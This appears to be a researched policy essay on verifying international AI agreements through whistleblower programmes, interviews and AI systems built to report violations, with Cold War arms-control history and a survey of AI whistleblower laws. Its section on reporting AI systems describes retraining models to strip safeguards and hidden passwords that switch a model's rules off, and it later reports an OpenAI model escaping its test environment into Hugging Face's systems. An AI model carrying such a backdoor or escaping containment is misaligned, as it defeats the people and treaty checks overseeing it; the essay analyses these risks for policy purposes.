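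People could report to the technical body, anonymously if they wished, or through a domestic channel connected to it. They could also report to the government of any party. A Chinese engineer could therefore give Washington evidence of a secret Chinese training run, and China would have to treat the engineer as a protected whistleblower. The same would apply to an American engineer who gave Beijing evidence of a secret American run. Most governments now regard such disclosures as espionage, so this may be the hardest part of the clause for either country to accept.

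The engineer would have good reason to avoid the technical body. It must protect whistleblowers' identities, but the same article also requires it to give all the information it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. A report about a secret Chinese site would therefore reach Beijing. Even without the engineer's name, its details might point to the few people who knew them.

An inspection would then need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China. The article makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could veto an inspection of its own site. Complaints about retaliation would go to the same council, so the agreement's institutions could not reliably provide the protection promised in the clause to whistleblowers against either country. A report could still be valuable, because the other government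 would know where to point its satellites and could respond with sanctions. The draft also allows military action as a last resort.

### Whether staff are free to speak

Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about a similar programme. In their version, people certain to know the relevant facts would travel regularly to a neutral facility, where they could speak without fear of retaliation. Whistleblowers and their families might receive permanent sanctuary in a country aligned with neither side. Alternatively, a large group could answer questions on a computer system over many days, and the system would release only the combined results.

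To protect unrelated secrets, each person might ideally answer only yes or no, and both governments would see only the total. Suppose 500 people took part and one reported a violation. The verifier would not know where to look or whether the answer was honest. The accused government would see the same total and could threaten all 500. A more detailed answer would be more useful to an inspector, but it would also make the person easier to identify.

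Harack and colleagues describe three ways a government could get around a whistleblower programme: hide the violation from everyone taking part, choose loyal participants, or privately threaten participants and their families. Strict controls on computer systems might help with the first by proving that particular employees had seen particular information. Threats are harder to deal with because a government cannot easily show that no official has made one, even if it can show verifiers its law against retaliation and cases in which it enforced that law.

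For the rest of their analysis, they assume that whistleblower systems can be useful in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not for militaries or secret government projects. Baker and colleagues published a more detailed design the same month. Its compulsory visits and checks on the staff list make it harder to keep witnesses away from the verifier, but it also has no dependable way to overcome loyalty or private threats.

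Two other papers are more optimistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for asylum guarantees and for reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and estimates that governments could set one up in less than a year, assuming strong political support. "Feasible" here means that the programme needs no new technology, not that a whistleblower in a police state would be safe.

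Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify restrictions on AI research. Among those for detecting covert projects, he ranks whistleblowers first and judges that they and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective. The ranking is an informal judgement of costs and benefits, not a test result. It also partly reflects the weakness of the alternatives, since experiments on a few chips leave little for instruments to detect.

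| Proposal | Who receives reports | What it protects | How it treats China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | A rival state or a third party, in a building that the verifier secures | Anonymity, through visits of equal length; possibly rewards and asylum | As a possible party that the United States would have its own reasons to watch, and the reverse |
| The draft treaty | The technical body, a domestic channel or any party's government | Whistleblowers, relatives and associates, against any retaliation; asylum | As joint leader of the coalition, with its own verification effort |
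| Harack and colleagues | The verifier and the accused state, which both see the combined answers | Anonymity, or sanctuary in a non-aligned country | Like any state, able to hide work, choose loyal staff and make threats |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Whoever runs the surveillance-resistant channels | Whistleblowers, through asylum guarantees | As the other party to an agreement with the United States, with the resources to cheat |
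| Scher | Verification authorities, perhaps drawn from several signatories | Anonymity; protection from retaliation; asylum that includes family | As joint leader of the same coalition as in the draft treaty |

These proposals assume that both China and the United States will cheat if they can. Most of them also need China's cooperation to set up the system that would detect Chinese cheating.

### Changes from Rotblat's scheme

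Rotblat wanted every citizen to have a legal duty to report violations. The AI proposals concentrate on people with inside knowledge, and the draft treaty protects those who report without compelling anyone to do so. Baker and colleagues would require the host government to send its employees to the meeting, but the employees would not have to accuse anyone. This requirement is easier to verify than a duty to report, because outsiders can count how many engineers attended but cannot tell how many citizens knew about a violation and kept quiet.

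The AI proposals would also allow anonymous reports, which Rotblat ruled out. Baker and colleagues would check the allegation instead of the person who makes it. A report that a minister approved secret research in a conversation is harder to check than a number that inspectors can compare with a declaration.

Rotblat preferred to rely on conscience rather than rewards. Baker and colleagues would use both, but pay only after someone had independently confirmed the allegation. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the commission collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body could not copy it exactly, because a government caught with a secret data centre might never pay the fine needed to fund the reward. Payment is optional in the draft treaty's commentary, because governments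 might see it as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

Some evidence supports paying whistleblowers. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers from 15 industries in cases from 1978 to 2020. Their findings suggest that programmes work better when they offer financial rewards and protection. But everyone in the sample had blown the whistle, so the cases cannot show how many people in similar positions stayed silent, or whether money would have changed their minds.

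The AI researchers still appeal to conscience, as Rotblat did. The draft treaty's commentary suggests that people working on a secret project might report it because they fear superintelligence themselves. Scher wants world leaders to encourage whistleblowing and to declare that taking part in forbidden research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. He cites a 1973 order in which James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Like the publicity for reporting laws that Bohn wanted to require of governments, such a declaration would be visible to foreigners, but a government could contradict it in private.

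### Interviews

Unlike whistleblower programmes, interviews can produce evidence even when nobody wants to help. Two engineers might give different dates for the same training run, or a manager might be unable to explain what a team of 40 people did all year. The draft treaty would require the United States and China to interview people who used to work on restricted research or now work in related fields. Verifiers would also track these researchers' employment, much as Rotblat wanted scientists to notice when colleagues changed jobs.

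The number of people to interview depends on which groups verifiers include. The draft treaty estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that the most important hardware companies employ around a million people. Verifiers could regularly interview all of the AI companies' researchers, but only a sample of the hardware companies' employees.

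Proposals differ on who should be present when researchers are interviewed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for interviews in neutral locations with guarantees of safety. The draft treaty and Scher would allow the researcher's home government to oversee the interviews, to guard against misconduct by the interviewers. This is a reasonable protection against foreign spies, but it would discourage the most useful answers, because an engineer is unlikely to contradict the official account while an official is listening. A government observer might do less harm if the engineer could also speak to the verifier alone, as Baker and colleagues propose for whistleblowers.

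Better lie detection would make treaty inspectors' interviews more effective, but it would also help security services find whistleblowers. Scher lists research into it as an option but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, although the CIA requires them for all its staff. Baker and colleagues advise against developing the technology because governments could abuse it.

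Whistleblower programmes and interviews both need the host state's cooperation to work well. Without it, foreign governments could run a website for whistleblowers but could not arrange regular private meetings with a company's engineers. Interviewers need the host to admit them and make the right people available. Refusal would be suspicious, and a treaty could define it as a violation. A careful government with a secret laboratory would instead cooperate fully at its declared ones and keep the secret laboratory's staff away from interviewers. Of the three personnel-based layers, only national intelligence can readily operate without the host's permission.

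### AI systems that report violations

If automation leaves fewer people to report a covert programme, AI systems might do so instead. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Some potential witnesses would then remain even if a government replaced its human staff.

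However, the developer controls the training and could remove this behaviour or never include it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines a similar proposal for models that refuse to help break treaties. A developer could retrain such a model until it stopped refusing, or build in a secret password that switched its rules off. Research on making safeguards hard to remove mostly assumes an attacker who uses less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for the original training. A government might be willing to use more than the original training did if it could do so secretly.

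Verifiers could look for tampering in models that developers had declared, but not in undeclared ones, by rerunning parts of the training, examining the records, and confirming that the model in use is the one they checked. The paper estimates that developing reliable treaty-abiding models would take from one to 100 years, with a question mark after the higher figure. Governments might also reject models that put a treaty above the national interest.

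Baker and colleagues reply that somebody would have to remove the reporting behaviour or decide to leave it out, and that person could become a whistleblower. This helps only a little, since a few trusted engineers might be enough to do the work. Even an unaltered model could not report anything from a data centre with no outside connection, unless a person carried the message out. The requirement would be more useful against a company breaking its own government's rules, because the government could inspect the company's models and punish tampering.

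Scher describes an alternative in which the violator does not control the AI system that makes the report. Inspectors would require an AI reviewer to read all the code at declared high-risk organisations and report only possible violations to the inspectors. They would need to make sure that the reviewer saw all the code and that nobody could trick it. The reviewer could not check code that an organisation had written elsewhere.

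## The objection that reporting exposes only open societies

Most AI proposals would give every party the same reporting clause. Sceptics expect it to have a large effect in some countries and almost none in others.

### The argument in five steps

1. Insiders report a violation only when they can reach someone able to act on the report and can bear the personal cost.
2. A closed state can remove both conditions. It can watch the channel, and it can punish the people who use it and their families.
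3. A useful treaty on nuclear weapons or advanced AI must include at least one closed state, because closed states are among the few countries able to break it on a large scale.
4. The treaty applies the same reporting clause to all its parties.
5. The clause therefore raises the open party's risk of exposure by more than the closed party's, and binds the open party more tightly.

The argument requires only a lasting difference in reporting between the two countries, so a few brave people who report from the closed state would not refute it, even though they are exceptions to the second step.

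The move to the fifth step is weaker, because that step concerns what the clause adds. Even without a treaty, open states are more exposed than closed ones, since their journalists, courts and legislators already uncover a good deal. If they would uncover most large violations anyway, the clause adds little in those states. In a country with no safe channel for reporting, a monitoring office might add more, even if the total risk of exposure stayed lower.

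Sceptics can repair the argument by adding that negotiators will count a clause protecting informants as a substitute for inspections. An open state that accepted fewer inspections in return for such a promise from China or the Soviet Union would give up real assurance for a protection that might not be honoured.

### Free information for one side

American conservatives complained about this imbalance during the Cold War, though they were thinking more of newspapers and public hearings than of informants. In *The Verification Issue*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, Dewey (1987) argued that Moscow could check American compliance by following the media, public debate and congressional hearings, while the United States had no such source on the Soviet Union. Dewey's example was a missile-tracking radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which broke the Anti-Ballistic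 Missile Treaty. American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because it did not know to look there.

The open party therefore needs inspections to learn what the closed party can learn without them, and inspections expose secrets on both sides. In a 1951 report, the CIA observed that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but put more American secrets at risk. The agency expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from inspections of atomic research. It expected the United States to gain broader knowledge, such as the state of the Soviet economy and the quality of Soviet weapons, because Americans knew so little about Soviet life.

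Equal reporting duties favour the closed party, but equal inspection rights favour the open one, so a treaty containing both might benefit the two sides about equally. This weakens the sceptics' case a little. But because inspections favour the open party, the closed party has a reason to refuse them and call them spying, as Moscow did for most of the Cold War.

The dispute over a complete nuclear test ban was partly about how many on-site inspections each side would accept. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

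### Transparency against security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains such failures with a model of two states. One state might arm in secret. The other can offer it concessions in exchange for not arming, or respond to its arming with sanctions, an arms race or war. Both would be better off with a deal, because arms races and wars waste resources, but the deal has to meet two requirements.

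The first is transparency. Cheating must be likely enough to be detected that it is not worth trying. If the watching state's own spies and satellites can achieve this, the two states can sign a treaty without inspections. The naval powers could do so in the 1920s because battleships took years to build, usually in the open.

The second requirement is security. Monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An inspector who checks a base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. More monitoring makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. If the least monitoring that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible.

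In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed only compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the forbidden weapon, because the monitored state could admit enough inspectors. They therefore blame failed negotiations more on the other secrets inspectors might see than on distrust.

Closed states usually have more secrets that an inspection could expose. Coe and Vaynman compare a country that has a free press and civilian-owned sites to one where the government controls the press and the military owns the sites. Inspectors in the second country might discover corruption, economic weakness or dissent in the army, so it has more to fear from the same inspection, even if it is not cheating.

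Iraq suffered badly from this problem. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had hidden weapons work and guarded Saddam. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

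These cases concern inspectors, so applying them to insiders requires a further inference. A government can confine an inspector to certain rooms, but an engineer who decides to talk may know about everything in the building, including work that the treaty allows. Even governments that meant to comply would therefore have security reasons to fear a reporting office. Saddam feared that inspectors would help plotters, and an office where any Iraqi could speak privately to foreigners would have worried him at least as much.

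### The same problem in AI talks with China

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. One data centre may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Monitors checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. AI tools would help them learn more from the same records, including those collected years earlier. Better monitoring might therefore lead the inspected government to offer less access.

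In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so alike and so intermingled that checking one means looking into the other. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI systems recognisable, so that monitors need to see less.

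American openness is less of an advantage with AI than it was with missiles. Private companies own the leading American data centres, so by Coe and Vaynman's comparison, inspections should be fairly harmless. But the companies' training methods are among the secrets the US government most wants to keep from China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists the leaking of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of its proposal.

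Daley treats the two governments as facing much the same problem. Harack and colleagues are closer to the sceptics because they expect whistleblowers to be useful mainly in open settings. The complaint that a reporting clause would expose Americans but not Chinese combines their doubt about whistleblowers in closed settings with the older Cold War argument about which side gets information without effort.

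### Two bargains

Coe and Vaynman also analyse a version of their model in which both states can arm. Invented numbers can illustrate how unequal exposure affects this version. Suppose a secret project costs 2 units a month and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each month. Success would be worth 100 units more to the cheating state than the arms race that would follow if the deal collapsed. A month of cheating then has an expected value of 0.10 × 100 − 2 = 8 units.

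A state that cheats also risks losing its share of the deal's benefits, either because the project succeeds and everyone sees the result or because somebody exposes it first. Suppose the project has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each month, and the monthly chance of exposing an unfinished project is 30 per cent in the open state and 5 per cent in the closed one. The chance that cheating comes to light in a given month is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37 in the open state and 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145 in the closed one.

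A state keeps its word if its share of the benefits, multiplied by the chance of losing that share, is at least 8 units. The open state therefore needs a share of at least 8 ÷ 0.37, or about 22 units, and the closed state needs at least 8 ÷ 0.145, or about 55. In the table, a reporting clause raises exposure in the open state to 50 per cent.

| Situation | Share the open state needs | Share the closed state needs | Total |
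|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting clause | 22 | 55 | 77 |
| Clause works only in the open state | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Clause also raises exposure in the closed state from 5 to 9 per cent | 15 | 44 | 59 |

If the deal is worth 90 units in total, the open and closed states can sign it without a reporting clause, and the closed state gains from its secrecy. It will cheat unless it receives at least 55 units, which leaves the open state with at most 35. Two equally open states would need only 22 units each and could split the benefits evenly. A reporting clause that works only in the open state lets the closed state demand more, because the open state will now comply for 15 units.

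If the deal is worth only 60 units, the closed state's secrecy deprives it of everything it could have gained. The parties together need 77 units to stay honest, so neither can trust the other to comply and they do not sign. A clause that works only in the open state reduces the total they need to 70, which is still more than the deal is worth. The closed state could make the deal possible by admitting inspectors or letting a few more people talk. If it refuses, it loses its share of the gains and faces an arms race.

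Between these cases, one-sided exposure can help. If a deal is worth 72 units, the parties would fail to agree without the clause but could sign with it, even if nobody in the closed state ever used it. The open state would then get a small share of the benefits instead of none.

The example leaves out legislatures, which may reject a treaty that looks unfair even if it would leave their country better off. It also assumes that exposure always leads to punishment.

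### After detection

In a 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?".

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarizes Iklé's argument about how a country could respond when another violates a treaty. The injured country could restore the military position that would have existed without the treaty. Iklé thought this a poor deterrent, because a cheating country would gain if undetected and be no worse off if caught. He wanted the injured country to build up its forces beyond that level, so that the violator risked ending up weaker than before. That requires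 voters to accept higher military spending and a more dangerous rivalry. Iklé also expected little from world opinion, because he thought people would soon forget a violation.

His argument adds a second imbalance to the sceptics' case. When an insider exposes an American violation, newspapers, courts and Congress can put pressure on the government without help from abroad. When an insider exposes a violation by a closed state, almost all the pressure has to come from other governments, which may not want to apply it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, contends that Washington typically avoids acting on opponents' violations to protect the arms control process, and keeps observing agreements long after the other side has broken them. Dewey had complained in 1987 that Moscow faced almost no penalty for its breaches. But two years later Moscow admitted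 that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

Roberts was more hopeful than Iklé. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling complaints, and the UN Security Council had taken on a role in enforcing them. But governments often ignored violations that did not threaten them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Roberts counted North Korea as a partial success for sanctions, but it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

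The quality of the evidence also matters. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, and many friendly governments did not believe the accusation. An engineer with documents might be more convincing than an American official with satellite pictures, though the accused government would call the engineer a traitor or a foreign agent.

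With AI, other governments may have less time to respond. Daley points out that a verification regime that discovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning. An insider who waits until they are safely abroad may report too late for anyone to prevent the damage.

### Openness as an asset

Dewey's own premise provides a reply to his complaint. If American politics forces Washington to comply, an American promise is worth more than a Soviet one, and a rival has better reason to make concessions in return for it. The political scientist James Fearon made a related argument about threats in 1994. He reasoned that leaders who back down in public suffer politically at home, and that democratic leaders probably suffer more, so other governments can take their public commitments more seriously. Although treaty promises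 differ from threats, a reporting clause would make breaking them more politically damaging at home in much the same way.

Coe and Vaynman's model supports part of this reply. A state that nobody can monitor cannot credibly commit to an agreement, so its rival offers it nothing. But the reply needs qualifying, because in the example with invented numbers, the open state's credibility both helps make a deal possible and lets the other side offer it less. Which effect matters more depends on whether the parties are struggling to reach any agreement or dividing the benefits of one they can easily reach.

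Open societies also produce a lot of misleading information. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord argued in 1999 that openness can make a crisis worse, because foreign governments may miss the official position among the public statements and notice the most hostile ones. A reporting clause would create a similar problem. If American employees sent 100 mistaken reports a year and Chinese employees sent none, Beijing could present them as proof of American cheating. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make any deal harder to sustain, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply. The open party would need a trusted body to investigate reports before either government could exploit them.

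Another reply is that an open state that means to comply loses nothing by exposure, and reports might even help it by revealing violations it did not know about. In *On Disarmament* (1961), Szilard imagined an American president telling the public that over-zealous agencies might be hiding bombs against the government's wishes, and asking citizens to find them.

The reply is sound for violations, but insiders may also disclose lawful secrets, and a government that means to comply today may want to remain free to stop if it suspects its rival of cheating. Even so, leaving out the clause that lets citizens report would not reduce the worst danger to an honest open state, which is undetected cheating by the other side.

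### Unequal rights for unequal exposure

A treaty could compensate the open party with stronger inspection rights in the closed state. Szilard thought that each country should choose its own means of convincing the others, and that any country that remained unconvinced could leave the treaty. He expected the presidential appeal to work well in America, but he thought Soviet citizens might not know what to make of a similar appeal because they would find it hard to believe that an agency had acted against their government's orders.

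He raised the matter with Khrushchev in October 1960 and discussed it further in Moscow that December. He came away convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider creating conditions in which its citizens could report violations, but less sure that it could succeed.

Openly unequal inspection is hard to negotiate between equals. The Allies imposed it on Germany after the First World War and the Security Council imposed it on Iraq after the Gulf War, but both countries had just been defeated. British and French officials believed that the inspection of Germany had worked, although Melman later cited Weimar Germany as a case of successful secret arms production. China would be very unlikely to accept such unequal terms from the United States, and would probably point out that American companies have more of the advanced chips.

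Equal inspection rights limited to well-chosen sites look more promising. In early talks on the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, Washington proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors could demand the same access to American stealth and radar work. The final treaty let each side monitor what left one of the other's missile factories. At the Soviet factory, American inspectors used a sensor that could distinguish a banned missile from a similar permitted one without revealing the latter's design. Both sides had the same formal rights, but the Americans learned things that the Soviets could not have found in a newspaper.

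Moscow accepted inspections partly because its leaders had changed their minds about the danger, concluding that the military opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. If they had still believed, as Saddam did, that inspectors threatened their hold on power, clever equipment might not have been enough.

A neutral monitor is another form of compensation, because it could see a great deal but tell the other government only whether the state was complying. Coe and Vaynman observe that both sides would have to trust the monitor to be honest and free of the rival's spies. The UN inspectors in Iraq lost that kind of trust.

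### Evidence that could decide the matter

Coe and Vaynman predict that two open adversaries would reach arms control agreements more easily than an open and a closed one, but they do not test this. A test would be hard because open states seldom become serious military rivals. Records of past negotiations might be better evidence. If officials rejected reporting clauses because they expected only their own citizens to use them, the objection has influenced real decisions. If they worried mainly about spying, the problem sceptics describe is one that negotiators faced in another form.

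Szilard proposed an experiment that could measure the imbalance directly. Small government committees would hide real bombs and rockets, use lies and threats to keep them hidden, and earn a bonus for every year they succeeded. The government would give an international commission a sealed description of each hiding place, mixed with envelopes containing blank paper. When a citizen reported a bomb, the government would identify the matching envelope. Other countries could open 50 envelopes at random and work out what fraction of the hidden bombs the public had found, and how quickly.

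A modern version might hide decoy racks of AI chips in both countries. If people reported 30 out of 40 racks within a year in one country and two out of 40 in the other, negotiators could measure the gap in reporting. A closed state could spoil the test by rewarding people who found the decoys and arresting people who found anything else. But a very low score would still show that people stayed silent when their government had invited them to speak.

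It is more useful to measure how much a safe channel raises the chance of exposure in the closed state. In the example with a deal worth 60 units, that chance has to rise only from 5 to 9 per cent a month for the parties to sign, even though it would still be 50 per cent in the open state. Cases in which insiders from closed states tried to reach foreign governments, whether they succeeded or failed for lack of a channel, would therefore be better evidence than counts of leaks in democracies.

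## Reporting channels for AI company staff in the United States and Europe

The laws protecting AI company staff who report violations are new and patchy. Most cover reports about companies that endanger the public, and very few would help an engineer report their own government to a treaty body. Yet sceptics of societal verification usually assume that insiders in open states can report a violation without ruining themselves.

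### The "right to warn"

The campaign for AI whistleblower laws grew out of a dispute over exit agreements. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

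A treaty could partly solve the second problem by making a hidden training run a violation. But countries would have to write the treaty's rules into national law before an employee could rely on them in court.

### Five sets of rules

California legislated first, with *California SB 53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a scale that only leading developers reach. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, to take effect at the start of 2027. The act requires large developers to report safety incidents but has no whistleblower section, so their staff rely on the state's general labour law.

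The main US federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the act in mid-October.

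Congress might also weaken the state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes one such plan in the House, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Whether their whistleblower provisions survived would depend on the final wording.

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 sets safety duties for developers of the most capable models, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces them. The office opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act. The United Kingdom relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, which covers every industry.

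| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the act; specific and substantial dangers from a "catastrophic risk" | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | A lawsuit, a court order against retaliation, legal fees |
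| New York's labour law | Current and former employees, some contractors | Illegal acts; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and American public bodies | A lawsuit, reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| S.1792 (a bill) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Managers, the US attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages |
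| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants, and people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in limited circumstances | Set by national law; the employer has to prove that it did not retaliate |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers, including agency staff | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health, safety or the environment, cover-ups | The employer and designated regulators; others under strict conditions | An employment tribunal, with no cap on compensation |

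### Who and what the laws leave out

Few people qualify for SB 53's special whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A purchasing manager who noticed the company buying chips for a building missing from its records would not qualify, because managing safety incidents is not part of the job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the manager for reporting illegal conduct to a government agency, but building an unrecorded data centre is not in itself illegal.

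The act also sets a high threshold for danger, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. New York's standard is lower and covers more workers, though legislators did not write it for AI.

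California's protection is fairly strong for employees who qualify. They need only show that reporting contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. From 2027, the state attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received, which should give the first official evidence of how much AI staff use the channel.

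S.1792 would protect more people and cover warnings about a wider range of dangers. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need for it with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected them.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) find several gaps in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in an analysis of the same name, written for two groups that support the bill. Employees who reported a danger would have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The bill does not define that term, so an employer could point to almost any response as a defence. The bill also leaves out researchers at independent organisations that test models before release, even though these researchers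 might be the first to notice a company misrepresenting the results.

Pay and immigration status can also keep people quiet. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares that an employee has yet to earn. Many engineers also hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, and the bill does not address immigration status. An engineer forced to leave the country might not consider double back pay an adequate remedy.

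Britain's whistleblowing law protects reports made outside the workplace most strongly when they go to a designated regulator, but Britain has no regulator dedicated to advanced AI. To get that protection, an engineer would have to present the problem as one of data protection, competition or workplace safety.

### Company channels and recent cases

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to let covered staff report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. Before SB 53, companies chose what to offer. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements, but most of its competitors had not published theirs by mid-2025. AIWI's *INSIDE AI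 #16* (2025), a newsletter from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, endorsed a call for every AI company to publish its policy.

Internal channels matter because many people try them first. AIWI cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, showing that about 75 per cent of the whistleblowers the SEC rewarded in 2021 had first raised the matter internally. Internal reporting is useful when managers do not know about a problem, but if they ordered the violation, it warns them that somebody has noticed.

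Known cases suggest that speaking up remains risky. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues do not claim to know which account is true, but they argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation and that coworkers draw their own conclusions about such dismissals. Her concerns also probably fell outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

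In October, Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's latest firings showed the danger of self-policing. Koch runs AIWI and so is an advocate in these disputes.

Other insiders have gone to public bodies. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes a Microsoft engineer who told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 that an image generator was producing violent pictures alongside images of children. Microsoft allegedly kept marketing it without significant changes. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York City Council that AI companies "are being extremely reckless given the stakes" (Jamaica Observer, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). SB 53 does not include city councils in its list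 of recipients.

These people warned about unsafe products or careless companies. None revealed a data centre or training run that a government was trying to hide, so their cases are only indirect evidence of what an engineer would do under a treaty.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Outside AI, the best available comparison is a set of 30 cases that Beri and Baker drew at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group. They used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields for each case, giving a range where information was missing. A typical case took them 90 to 180 minutes.

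| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| A grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
| Money among the motives | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The figure for moral motives gives some support to Rotblat's preference for conscience over money. Whistleblowers have an interest in claiming noble reasons, but Beri and Baker looked for other people's accounts and compared the whistleblowers' incentives with those of colleagues who stayed silent. The lower figure for financial motives is weak evidence about whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Neither SB 53 nor S.1792 offers a reward.

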